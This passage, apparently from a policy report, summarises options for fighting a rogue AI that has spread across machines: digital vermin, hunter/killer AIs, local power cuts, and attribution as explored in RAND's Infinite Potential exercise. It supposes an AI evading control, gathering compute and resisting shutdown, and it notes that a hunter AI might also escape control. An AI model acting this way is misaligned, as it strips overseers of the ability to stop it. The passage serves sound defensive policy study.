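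The remaining option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer" AIs would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. A hunter might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it as well. It would, however, be able to use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI had to gather machines wherever it could.

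Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, but says they would probably be better when authorities can identify specific targets. His three options are therefore poorly suited to a few hundred copies on rented servers, which hosts could switch off with very little damage once someone found them. He concludes that governments should agree on joint responses before a crisis, and that the lack of good remedies makes prevention especially important.

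Governments would also need to know who or what was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as key to shaping the international response. A country is more likely to switch off servers on its territory at another government's request if it has good evidence that a rogue AI is using them.
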